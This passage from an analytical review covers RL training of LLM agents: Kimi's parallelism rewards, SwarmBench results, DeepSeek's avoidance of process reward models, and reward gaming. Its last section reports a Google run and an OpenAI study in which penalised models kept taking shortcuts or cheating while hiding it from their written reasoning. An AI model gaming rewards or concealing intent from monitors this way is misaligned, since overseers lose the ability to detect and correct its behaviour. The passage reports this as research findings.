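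None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the auxiliary rewards, because the baseline is always a single agent, not an orchestrator trained without the bonuses. Moonshot reports that parallelism and accuracy both rose during training, but its choice of training tasks could also have caused this. It wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, so dividing the work would often have earned a higher task reward even without a bonus. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Moonshot's method the clearest public example of trained orchestration in the survey, but treats the company's figures for its scale as reported, not independently reproduced.

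### High parallelism without the largest time saving

K2.5 looks less impressive as an orchestrator in an outside test. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading batches of files and finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrator had to delegate, because it couldn't use tools or solve the task itself. Every orchestrator chose its sub-agents from the same pool of other models.

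One evaluation measured the parallelism rate, which is the average number of sub-agents running at once, and the parallelism gain, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it took. K2.5 had the highest rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as K2.5 on gain, with a slightly lower rate. K2.5 came ninth in average accuracy, with 32.8%, although it was second on two of the three kinds of task that mainly tested delegation.

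Gao, Jin and colleagues conclude that how an orchestrator divides the work matters more than how many sub-agents it runs. The gain is also an imperfect measure of how well the work is divided. If the time in sequence is the sum of the sub-agents' running times, five sub-agents that all run the same ten-minute search produce a gain of 5, although one would have been enough.

The benchmark can't show whether Moonshot's parallel bonus caused K2.5's combination of a high rate and a lower gain, though a reward for creating sub-agents could easily have this effect. It includes no version of K2.5 trained without the bonus, and the ten models differ in size, data and nearly everything else about their training. Qwen3.5, from another company, also had a much higher rate than the rest. The test ran K2.5 outside the system it was trained in, with different sub-agents and a rule against working alone,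 so the change of setting may explain some of its poor results.

### Whether later Kimi models kept the design

Moonshot appears to have kept the design for its next model, K2.6. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page, lists rewards for the quality of the result, "true parallelism" and the completion of subtasks, and describes the same frozen sub-agents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* names the same training method and gives a maximum of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. For K2.5, Zhang gives limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps.

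The help page could describe a different reward from the one in K2.5. A reward for true parallelism might depend on how much time the sub-agents save, which would be harder to exploit than a reward for creating them. The page might also be describing the same reward more simply.

The public descriptions of K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, are less informative. The launch post from Kimi (2026) mentions an analysis that used more than 20 sub-agents at once, but no reward for parallel work. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says only that the reinforcement learning covered general, agentic and coding domains. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot trained nine specialised models and then trained a single model to imitate them. Moonshot could have used the parallel reward to train any of the agentic specialists, so these accounts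 don't show whether it dropped the reward.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using process reward models (PRMs) in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), its report on a model that learned to reason largely from rule-based rewards. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, DeepSeek expected the model to exploit any learned scorer, and retraining the scorer would take more resources and complicate the system.

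DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training small relative to the extra computation. This differs from 2024, when Shao and colleagues at the company found a small benefit with a much smaller model. DeepSeek published no figures from the later attempts, so readers can't tell whether the problem was the scorer, the way its scores were summed or the size of the run. Other researchers found padding and repetition in models trained with PRMs, which supports DeepSeek's concern about gaming, although better ways of combining the scores prevented some of these failures.

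DeepSeek did reward one visible property of the reasoning, the share of words in the intended language, because its model tended to mix languages. In an ablation, this reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. Few companies report so plainly that an auxiliary reward lowered performance.

Moonshot's more recent approach also checks results where possible. *Kimi K2.5* describes rule-based rewards for the outcomes of reasoning and agentic tasks, with a model as judge for qualities that rules can't capture, such as helpfulness and the right level of detail. Coding and search agents receive rewards from such judges in addition to the verified rewards, and the judges use several scoring guides to make any one of them harder to exploit. Learned scorers are therefore used in large-scale training, but this use is quite different from scoring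 every step with a PRM.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported an accident that shows another risk of rewarding a visible process. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, one training run mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

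A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement and missed the growing share of hidden shortcuts. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This is more informative than most anecdotes about gaming because Google measured the behaviour separately from the model's description of it. It is still one accident in one run, and the size of the effect could be quite different with another model or a weaker penalty. The direction of the effect is better established. In a deliberate experiment, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, and it learned to hide its intent while it kept cheating.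 The risk is probably lower for step rewards in mathematics, because leaving out a necessary step can make the answer wrong, whereas a model can leave out the mention of a shortcut and still benefit from taking it.
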